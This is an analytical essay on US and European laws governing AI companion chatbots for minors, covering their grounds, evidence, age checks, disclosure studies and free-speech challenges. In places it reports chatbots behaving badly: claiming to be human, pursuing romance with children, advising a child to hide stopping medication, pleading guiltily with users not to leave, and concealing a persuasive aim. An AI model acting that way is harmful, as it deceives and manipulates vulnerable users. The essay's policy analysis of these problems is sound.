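About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, 24% use them at least weekly and 11% use them daily. These figures come from a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, cited in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a higher estimate from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that three-quarters of teenagers use companions. Surveys can differ this much if one counts anyone who has ever tried a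 companion, or includes general-purpose chatbots. The weekly and daily figures are more useful to a legislator, because a teenager who tried a companion once needs little protection. However, those figures are nearly two years old.

There is much less evidence about effects. The main trials of companion systems recruited adults, and the trial of Flourish recruited undergraduates. None of them shows how a month with a warm chatbot affects a fourteen-year-old. It might affect her more than it would an adult, because she is still learning how friendship works, or less, because she sees her friends at school every day. Researchers would find it hard to justify giving a companion chatbot to a child who didn't already use one. They could instead recruit teenagers who already do and randomly assign some to safer settings.

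In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about reports from parents. According to the committee's analysis, these included chatbots that pursued romantic relationships with children, claimed to be human and to feel abandoned, and told a child how to hide that they had stopped taking medication. These reports are serious, but they cannot show how often this happens. Common Sense Media says that extensive research shows AI companions are unsafe for anyone under 18. Its own tests show that chatbots can promote dangerous activities, which is reason enough to correct their replies. However, the tests do not show how the average teenage user fares.

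### California's Adam's Law

Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. It had passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The bill's number is SB 1119, as the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) confirms. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* mistakenly calls it Senate Bill 3001, the number of a Hawaiian law mentioned in the same article.

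Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. They protect everyone under 18, and they can apply to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as to products sold as companions. The law has five main parts:

- **Default settings.** A child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, with notifications and memory of past conversations turned off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, a provider may leave memory on if it has effective safeguards.
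- **Crisis response.** Providers must refer children at risk of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and must do more if the threat is credible and imminent.
- **Barred behaviour.** Providers must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. These include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.
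- **Safety plans.** Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a provider must assess the risks to children and reduce them. It must also publish a child safety policy and, from 2029, submit to independent audits.
- **Liability.** Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue for damages, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

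Under California's "Adam's Law", a provider that bars children avoids most of the duties, but it must still check ages and publish how it does so, and it can be fined if it fails. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, is therefore only partly right in reporting that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18.

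### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), S9051-B, bans twelve categories of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chatbots may not suggest that they are human or feel emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. They may not use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. The Act also bans sexual material, encouragement of self-harm or secrecy, and putting engagement ahead of safety.

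The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, except tools limited to tasks such as customer service. The attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and can extend its bans to other features that simulate companionship. The law sets no time limits, requires no alerts to parents and gives families no new right to sue. Parents can't waive the bans, so the father with the shy son could not choose a chatbot with a personality for him.

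The provisions of the two laws need different grounds:

| Provision | State | Ground it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement of suicide or self-harm | Both | Preventing serious harm, which would justify the rule for adults too |
| No claims to be human or to have feelings | Both | Preventing deception |
| No romance or claimed special relationship | Both | Children's weaker judgement about attachment |
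| No flattery | Both, in different terms | Protecting judgement that is still developing |
| Limits on memory | Both | Privacy, and the provider's power over attached users |
| No requests for purchases to keep the relationship going | California | Preventing exploitation |
| Time limits | California | Protecting sleep, schoolwork and friendships |
| Alerts to parents | California | Parents' authority and duty of care |
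| Risk assessments and audits | California | Precaution while evidence is thin |
| Age checks | Both | None of their own; they are only as justified as the rules they serve |

The time limits have the weakest support, because the evidence on long use consists of correlations among adults. They also treat all use alike, so if Nadia spends two hours revising chemistry with a chatbot, she can't ask it about the break-up that evening. TechNet, an industry group, made a similar objection about seventeen-year-olds doing schoolwork. A parent who has linked an account can lift the limit, so the rule is strictest for teenagers with the least attentive parents.

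### Age checks and adults' privacy

To treat children differently, a provider must find out which users are children, which means checking adults as well. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California lets providers either determine every user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. Applying them to everyone could be reasonable for a homework app, but not for a companion app for adults, whose users would lose romantic interactions and be limited to two hours a day.

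California's method of checking age reveals little about users. From 2027, parents can set up a child's device to send apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 16, without identifying the child. But if a fifteen-year-old borrows his mother's laptop, it will send apps an adult's age bracket.

New York's approach is harder to evade and more intrusive. A provider must withhold the twelve features from a user until it has checked her age, and it can't accept her word that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to check, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps her anonymous to the provider, and it must delete the data immediately after the check.

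Any estimate of age will produce mistakes. Suppose an app has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software misjudges 5% of each group. It would treat 5,000 children as adults and 45,000 adults as children. Those adults could prove their age another way, but some would prefer not to give a document to a company that also holds their conversations about sex or illness. Deletion rules reduce this privacy risk but don't remove it. The burden of age checks is easier to justify for a companion sold for romance than for a chatbot that helps with spreadsheets, though New York's law covers both.

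### When a parent is the danger

A parent who is alerted that a child is planning suicide can lock away medicines and stay with the child. But an alert could also reveal a teenager's sexuality to parents who would throw him out for being gay, or reveal to an abusive father that his daughter has been talking about him.

California's legislators narrowed this duty over the summer. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July would have required the provider to notify a linked parent within twelve hours of signs of a substantial risk of many kinds of harm. The final law covers only credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm. It requires the provider to tell the child when it alerts a parent, and forbids alerts that risk serious harm to the child.

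Lecher reports that providers must alert parents, but the final text lets a provider connect the child directly to a crisis line instead. This protects an abused daughter, but it also lets a provider comply without warning a loving parent in time. After a death or serious self-harm connected with the chats, the provider must notify a parent where practicable, and this requirement doesn't repeat the exception for children whom an alert would endanger.

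The exception works only if the provider knows about the danger, and a frightened child may never mention it. Providers could reduce the risk by letting teenagers name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Some teenagers would still stop confiding in the chatbot once they knew anyone else might find out.

### Does New York's law ban ordinary conversation?

If Nadia asks which of two opening sentences is better and the chatbot replies "I prefer the second", that seems to be a personal opinion. If she seems upset while asking about chemistry and the chatbot asks whether she is all right, that is an unprompted question about her emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

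The memory rule could make children less safe. If a boy told a chatbot on Monday that he had thought about suicide, the chatbot could not use that information on Tuesday, because New York's text, unlike California's law, has no exception for safety. New York's text also bans flattery without defining it, while California's law bars only praise that is "disproportionate to the context".

Broad wording makes the law harder to evade. A provider forbidden only to let its chatbot say "I love you" could let it say "You're all I think about" instead. But with penalties of $25,000 per violation, a cautious provider may remove kind questions along with manipulative ones. New York's attorney general can issue rules to clarify the law, and should begin with an exception for safety and examples of permitted replies.

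### OpenAI's support and its critics

OpenAI spent much of 2025 opposing state AI laws, according to Forlini. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure "contained numerous loopholes", and a coalition objected to OpenAI writing its own rules. The partners halted the effort, and OpenAI joined Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic in negotiations over what became Adam's Law. OpenAI then endorsed the law, saying it combined "strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

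Critics suspect that companies support such laws in order to weaken them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Adam's Law lost some provisions in the legislature, including punitive damages and a general duty not to expose children to unreasonable risk, both of which appear in CalMatters' record of earlier versions. But legislators strengthened the bill after July, adding the bans on romantic interest, claims of a special relationship and encouragement of emotional reliance. Forlini's source would not disclose which points were most contentious, so outsiders can't tell which changes OpenAI wanted.

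The final law also dropped a less noticed provision that may matter more. The July version would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, but under the final law the full audit reports stay confidential and only summaries are published. The provision was worth keeping because so little is known about how AI companions affect minors.

### A federal ban?

States have acted largely because Congress hasn't. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (October 2026) described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump warned states not to regulate it either. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would go further than California by prohibiting emotionally immersive companions for minors. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy calls the bill a starting point and argues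 that anything short of prohibition is unlikely to remove the risks reliably.

Two Harvard scholars reply in the same exchange that blocking access also does harm, because teenagers need to become fluent with AI and would lose whatever help it gives them. A boy who can't tell his parents that other pupils are bullying him may first tell a chatbot, and a good one would help him decide which adult to approach. Adam's Law expressly allows age-appropriate information about bullying and abuse. But strict rules can lead providers to exclude minors altogether, and Character.ai announced after several lawsuits that it would do so. A teenager who gets past the age check will use the adult version, with none of the protections for children.

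The Harvard scholars would instead have a minor choose the chatbot's role, such as tutor or companion, at the start of each conversation. The role would stay fixed, and providers could switch off the companion role below a certain age. This would stop a calculus tutor from gradually becoming a confidant while keeping the tutor available. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, since a girl who tells her chemistry tutor that she wants to die should get help in that conversation.

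## Do the measures fit their grounds, and does free speech allow them?

A restriction with a good ground can still fail because it does little to serve that ground or because it limits protected speech. California's SB 243 could fail for either reason. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, eleven months before Adam's Law, and it protects adults as well as children.

### SB 243, duty by duty

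The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), exempts bots that only do customer service or office work, video game bots that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. TechNet and other trade groups objected that the definition still covered general-purpose chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its bill analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025), that people become attached to those too, and cited a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT.

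SB 243 requires a provider to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. This duty closely fits its ground, preventing deception, because it arises only where someone could be deceived. But the Assembly committee's main example of a deceptive bot was a customer service program that a tester got to pose as a human caller from a dermatologist's office. SB 243 would probably not cover that call, since it exempts customer service.

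A provider must also maintain a protocol to prevent its companion from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details. Preventing deaths is the strongest ground in the law, and it applies to adults in crisis as much as to children. It is less certain that the duty prevents them. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, a 2026 editorial in a medical journal, objects that such rules check a provider's documents instead of how its chatbot responds to a distressed teenager. As the Raine case suggests, a chatbot could make every required referral and still give dangerous answers.

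A provider must tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing them sexual images or telling them to have sex. Every three hours, it must also remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The sexual content rule rests on children's immaturity and needs little further evidence. The break reminder is meant to limit long use, but a child who used Character.ai for two hours a day, the average reported for its active users, would never see it.

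The remaining duties concern information. Providers must warn that companions may not suit some minors, which gives parents very little information. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rise in that number could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had become more sensitive to signs of distress, or that the app had gained users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. TechNet feared lawsuits over a notice delayed by a glitch, although a user would have to show that the delay injured her.

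### What lawmakers removed

The bill was stricter when the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered it in April 2025. The table compares that version, as the committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes it, with the final law.

| Subject | Bill in April 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping users engaged | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No rule |
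| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For anyone who might be misled; every three hours only for known minors |
| Reports on suicide | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the provider referred users to crisis services |
| Audits by outsiders | Regular | None |

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, called companion chatbots "uniquely addictive", and its rule on engagement was meant to address that. The Assembly committee understood the rule to cover unprompted messages such as "I miss you", which some apps send to users who have gone quiet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the rule, arguing that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify preventing all users, "especially adults", from experiencing chatbots in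 this way.

The objection to the wording was sound. A chatbot that asks a follow-up question encourages a response, so a rule against "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" could apply to nearly every conversation. But the legislature dropped the rule instead of narrowing it, and the final law doesn't cover how a companion behaves when a user wants to leave, although randomised experiments had already shown that such behaviour keeps people talking. The final law also omits the count of how often chatbots raised suicide themselves. That count would have been more useful than the count of referrals, because it would have measured something that providers may be doing wrong.

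New York's first companion law, S-3008C, came earlier in 2025 and requires the broader notice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) explains that providers must tell every user that the companion is AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm. This requires analysing intimate conversations, and the Forum warns that providers may keep more sensitive records as a result. California's law has the same drawback.

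### Do notices and reminders work?

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no notice. Another third saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

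The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI label, so the label made no meaningful difference. It probably added no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. But when people had read the instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

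That result changes what we can expect disclosure to do. The voters who debated basic income with an openly opposed chatbot changed their minds a good deal, but that trial did not compare the same conversation with and without a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made that comparison and found that a warning about the chatbot's purpose halved its influence. Their study cannot show which part of the warning mattered. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim may have put people off more than learning the aim itself, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas a voter at home could read the warning and leave.

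Labeling a written argument as AI-generated may make people judge it less persuasive without reducing its effect on their views. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), about 95% of the people who saw an authorship label believed it, but it did not significantly affect how much the message changed their views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed the arguments to AI.

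A notice may also fail to weaken attachment. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued this in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine. Many confide in it because it will not judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens the attachment. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is consistent with this, because people were fairly comfortable sharing personal information even with the cold versions of the chatbot, and more comfortable with the warm versions.

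Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could do harm, because telling an isolated person that her only source of support is not human may leave her feeling more alone. In the worst case, they suggest, someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own, and they cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide. One message cannot show that reminders cause such thoughts, and their paper reports no trial of reminders. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) raises similar concerns but recommends telling users explicitly that a chatbot is not a person and has no feelings. However, it studied who has lower well-being and did not test the remedy.

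Given this uncertainty, it would be sensible to separate the two messages that SB 243 combines. Users may not have noticed that they have been talking for three hours, but they usually know that they are not talking to a human, and a reminder of that could hurt someone who is describing her mother's death. A regulator could require reminders about time on a schedule, and reminders that the chatbot is not human only when a user asks or seems to be mistaken. A large provider could resolve much of the uncertainty by randomising the wording and timing of its reminders and measuring distress as well as time spent.

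### How American courts test a restriction on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. A court hearing a challenge to a law first asks whether the law depends on what someone says. If it does, the law is content-based, as a ban on using loudspeakers to criticise the mayor would be. A ban on all loudspeakers after eleven at night is content-neutral, because an officer can enforce it without listening to the words.

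A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which means the state needs a significant interest and the law must not burden much more speech than that interest requires. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Courts presume such laws unconstitutional, according to the Senate committee's analysis. They are more lenient about laws that regulate advertising and other commercial speech, and still more lenient when a law only requires a seller to state an uncontroversial fact about its product.

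Under these tests, whether a measure fits its ground becomes a legal question. California's AI notice serves an interest in preventing deception simply by being true. But if the state defends repeated reminders as a way to reduce emotional dependence, it has to show that they do, and the evidence for that is poor. When a legislature gives several grounds for a rule, the one it cares about most may be the hardest to prove.

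The warning that companions may not suit some minors is more open to a free speech challenge than the AI notice, because it expresses a judgement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called it overbroad, since some chatbots may pose no risk to minors. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and TikTok, sued New York in November 2026 over a similar law requiring mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes that law as forcing websites to speak for the state. According to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, a court had already blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

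A duty to reveal a political chatbot's sponsor would be more likely to survive a free speech challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld rules requiring political adverts to name who paid for them. A duty to publish the chatbot's instructions would go further, and a campaign would probably argue that it should not have to reveal its strategy. A short statement such as "this chatbot will try to persuade you to oppose the bus lane" would be easier to defend, and might keep much of the benefit that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

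### Is a chatbot's reply speech, and whose?

The best-known ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output came in Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death. The company behind Character.ai argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she questioned why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Her decision let the lawsuit continue but did not establish that a state may regulate chatbot replies however it likes.

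*Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the American think tank TechFreedom, argues that AI output is protected. The chatbot has no constitutional rights, but several people may have a claim. A provider chooses the instructions and values that shape the replies. A user who writes a character's personality and backstory resembles a novelist. Readers also have an interest in receiving the replies, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that this interest is part of the dispute.

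The listener's claim seems the most important. If a state forbade chatbots to explain the case for abolishing the police, readers would lose access to an argument, whether or not anyone at the provider had intended to make it. It would be strange if a government could censor a source from which millions learn about politics because a machine wrote the sentences. This is a good reason to treat most replies as speech, but it doesn't make every restriction on them unlawful, since human speech is also subject to laws against fraud and threats.

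The provider's claim depends more on how it made the system. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's law on "addictive feeds", which limits the personalised streams of posts that social media companies show to minors. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), Davila reasoned that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, and that this judgement can be expression. But he found no view about cats in a feed that shows cat videos because software predicts that the user will watch them, and called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests.

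A companion trained on whatever keeps people talking resembles the feed, because nobody chose its message. But the companion composes its words instead of arranging other people's posts, so a court might not extend the reasoning about the feed to it. Extending it would also give a provider whose staff wrote "please don't leave me" on purpose a better claim to be expressing something than one whose training produced the same words by accident. Listeners' rights avoid this odd result, since they don't depend on why the reply exists.

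### What the recent rulings allow

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites with a large share of sexual material check users' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the state may keep such material from children, and it regarded the burden on adults of proving their age as incidental. The ruling helps a state defend age checks for erotic companions. It is less helpful for defending age checks on a chatbot that mostly explains chemistry, because minors have a right to see nearly all of that chatbot's output.

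Lower courts have nevertheless begun to accept restrictions on ordinary social media. In June 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to restore an Ohio law requiring parental consent for users under 16. The lead opinion called the consent requirement a "marginal burden" aimed at children agreeing to platforms' terms unsupervised, according to ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026). On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick criticises the court for relying on selected horror stories and ignoring evidence that the effects on children are more mixed.

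Courts have split on time limits. In February 2026, a judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). Davila's ruling left California's one-hour default for minors' feeds in place. Both decisions came early in the litigation, and neither is a final ruling on whether the law is valid. A cap on chatbot sessions looks more like Virginia's rule because it cuts off the conversation itself, while California's rule limits only a method of choosing what to show. That is a problem for the default time limits in Adam's Law, which also have the weakest evidence behind them.

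*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) matters more for therapy. A Colorado counsellor challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning therapy that tries to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Supreme Court ruled for her, holding that the ban, as applied to a counsellor who only talks, restricts speech according to viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have tested it more strictly. A state therefore can't avoid the First Amendment by classifying a conversation as treatment. Illinois's ban on AI therapy differs in that it applies whatever view the chatbot expresses. Illinois would still have to explain why it forbids a conversation labelled therapy while allowing the same words labelled self-help.

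Lawsuits against AI laws have begun too, though the early ones offer little guidance on companion systems. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge refused to halt the ban because the state's interest in preventing harm weighed heavily in its favour. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) complains that he also held xAI's delay of almost three months against it, which has no bearing on whether the ban is constitutional. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI also sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems, again raising free-speech claims.

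FIRE, an American free-speech group, has objected to chatbot bills before they pass, including New York's S 5668, which would shut down certain AI companions for 24 hours whenever a user expressed possible thoughts of self-harm. That bill would fare badly on fit as well as on speech, since it would take company away from people when they may be suicidal.

### A ban on guilt-inducing farewells

Suppose a state bans companion systems from making users feel guilty for leaving. If Helen, the payroll clerk, types that she is going to bed, her companion can no longer legally reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

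A court would probably treat the reply as speech and the ban as content-based, because an inspector has to read the reply to know whether it breaks the rule. The state could answer that the plea is commercial speech because the company is trying to keep a customer. This argument is strongest when the user has to pay to stay, as did the woman who bought extra messages to win back her AI boyfriend. It is weaker for a free app, so the state should prepare for strict scrutiny.

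It would then need a compelling interest. The strongest evidence for one comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, which show that manipulative farewells cause people to stay. But the plea above delayed people by only about 26 seconds on average, and guilt did not explain why they stayed. A judge could reasonably doubt that so short a delay justifies censoring the plea. The philosophical argument for the ban is that pleading wrongs a user even when it does her no harm. That argument is more useful to a legislator than to a lawyer defending the ban, because courts usually expect evidence of harm.

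The ban would also fit its purpose badly. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" held people more than twice as long as the plea, although it involves no guilt. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, that line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the state could not treat the problem as limited to long-attached users. The ban would also cover fiction that users had chosen, such as a jealous vampire in a gothic romance. An exception for fiction would help, but the provider would have to decide which users wanted fiction.

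Finally, the state would have to show that no milder rule would be enough. One obvious candidate is a button that ends the conversation. The experiment had one in plain view, and people stayed anyway, perhaps because it appeared only after the chatbot's reply and pressing it brought up a confirmation prompt. A better rule would bar the provider from sending a user anything once she presses the button, until she chooses to return. If she typed a goodbye instead, the app would have to show her the button before any reply.

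This quiet rule applies whatever the companion would have said, blocking a kind farewell along with a manipulative one, so it has a good chance of facing only intermediate scrutiny. It also has a useful precedent in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), where the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail. The government was only enforcing the householder's decision. Helen would be in the same position, and a user who enjoys being begged to stay could turn the setting off. For adults, I would not expect the guilt ban to survive on the present evidence, but the quiet rule probably would.

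Suppose the ban protects only minors, and the user is sixteen-year-old Nadia. The state's interest is much stronger, because courts accept that protecting children can be a compelling interest. The loss is also smaller, since a plea to stay gives her no information or argument, and adults can still talk to vampire characters. Adam's Law already has a rule of this kind, which bars systems from discouraging breaks.

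A state would still have to deal with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California relied on studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court said they showed correlation at best. The evidence on farewells comes from random assignment, so it can show causation, but every participant was an adult. A provider's lawyers would point out that nobody has measured what such a message does to a sixteen-year-old.

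The ban for minors nonetheless has a reasonable chance of surviving in court. The Ohio ruling suggests that some judges will accept a light burden on children's access without demanding proof of each harm, and under Davila's reasoning a state could argue that it is regulating a design for holding attention. The state could improve its odds by listing the forbidden tactics precisely and including the promise of "one more thing". It could also apply the quiet rule to minors, with no option to switch it off, which would avoid most of the argument about content.

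### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting health or the rights of others, and are necessary in a democratic society. To assess proportionality, European courts ask whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for what it gains. A rule about content does not automatically face a test that few laws survive, and governments have more freedom to restrict commercial expression than political debate.

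Helen's case would therefore look different in Europe. The guilt ban can achieve part of its aim, since the plea does delay people. The quiet rule is milder for companies in some respects, but it is broader in that it also stops friendly goodbyes. A court would then weigh Helen's thirty-second delay, repeated across millions of users, against a provider's interest in sending one manipulative sentence. It could well uphold the ban if the law defined the forbidden replies clearly and left room for fiction.

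The same flexibility makes it easier for weak measures to survive in court. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. This notice did not reduce persuasion in the British experiment, but it prevents some deception and costs providers almost nothing, so a court would have little reason to strike it down. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots. Extending those rules to require disclosure of a chatbot's purpose would burden campaigns more, since people who read the chatbot's instructions also thought worse of the campaign and favoured stronger penalties against it. A campaign would have a fair complaint about that if its chatbot had been honest, but a much weaker one if the chatbot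 had been instructed to hide what it was doing.
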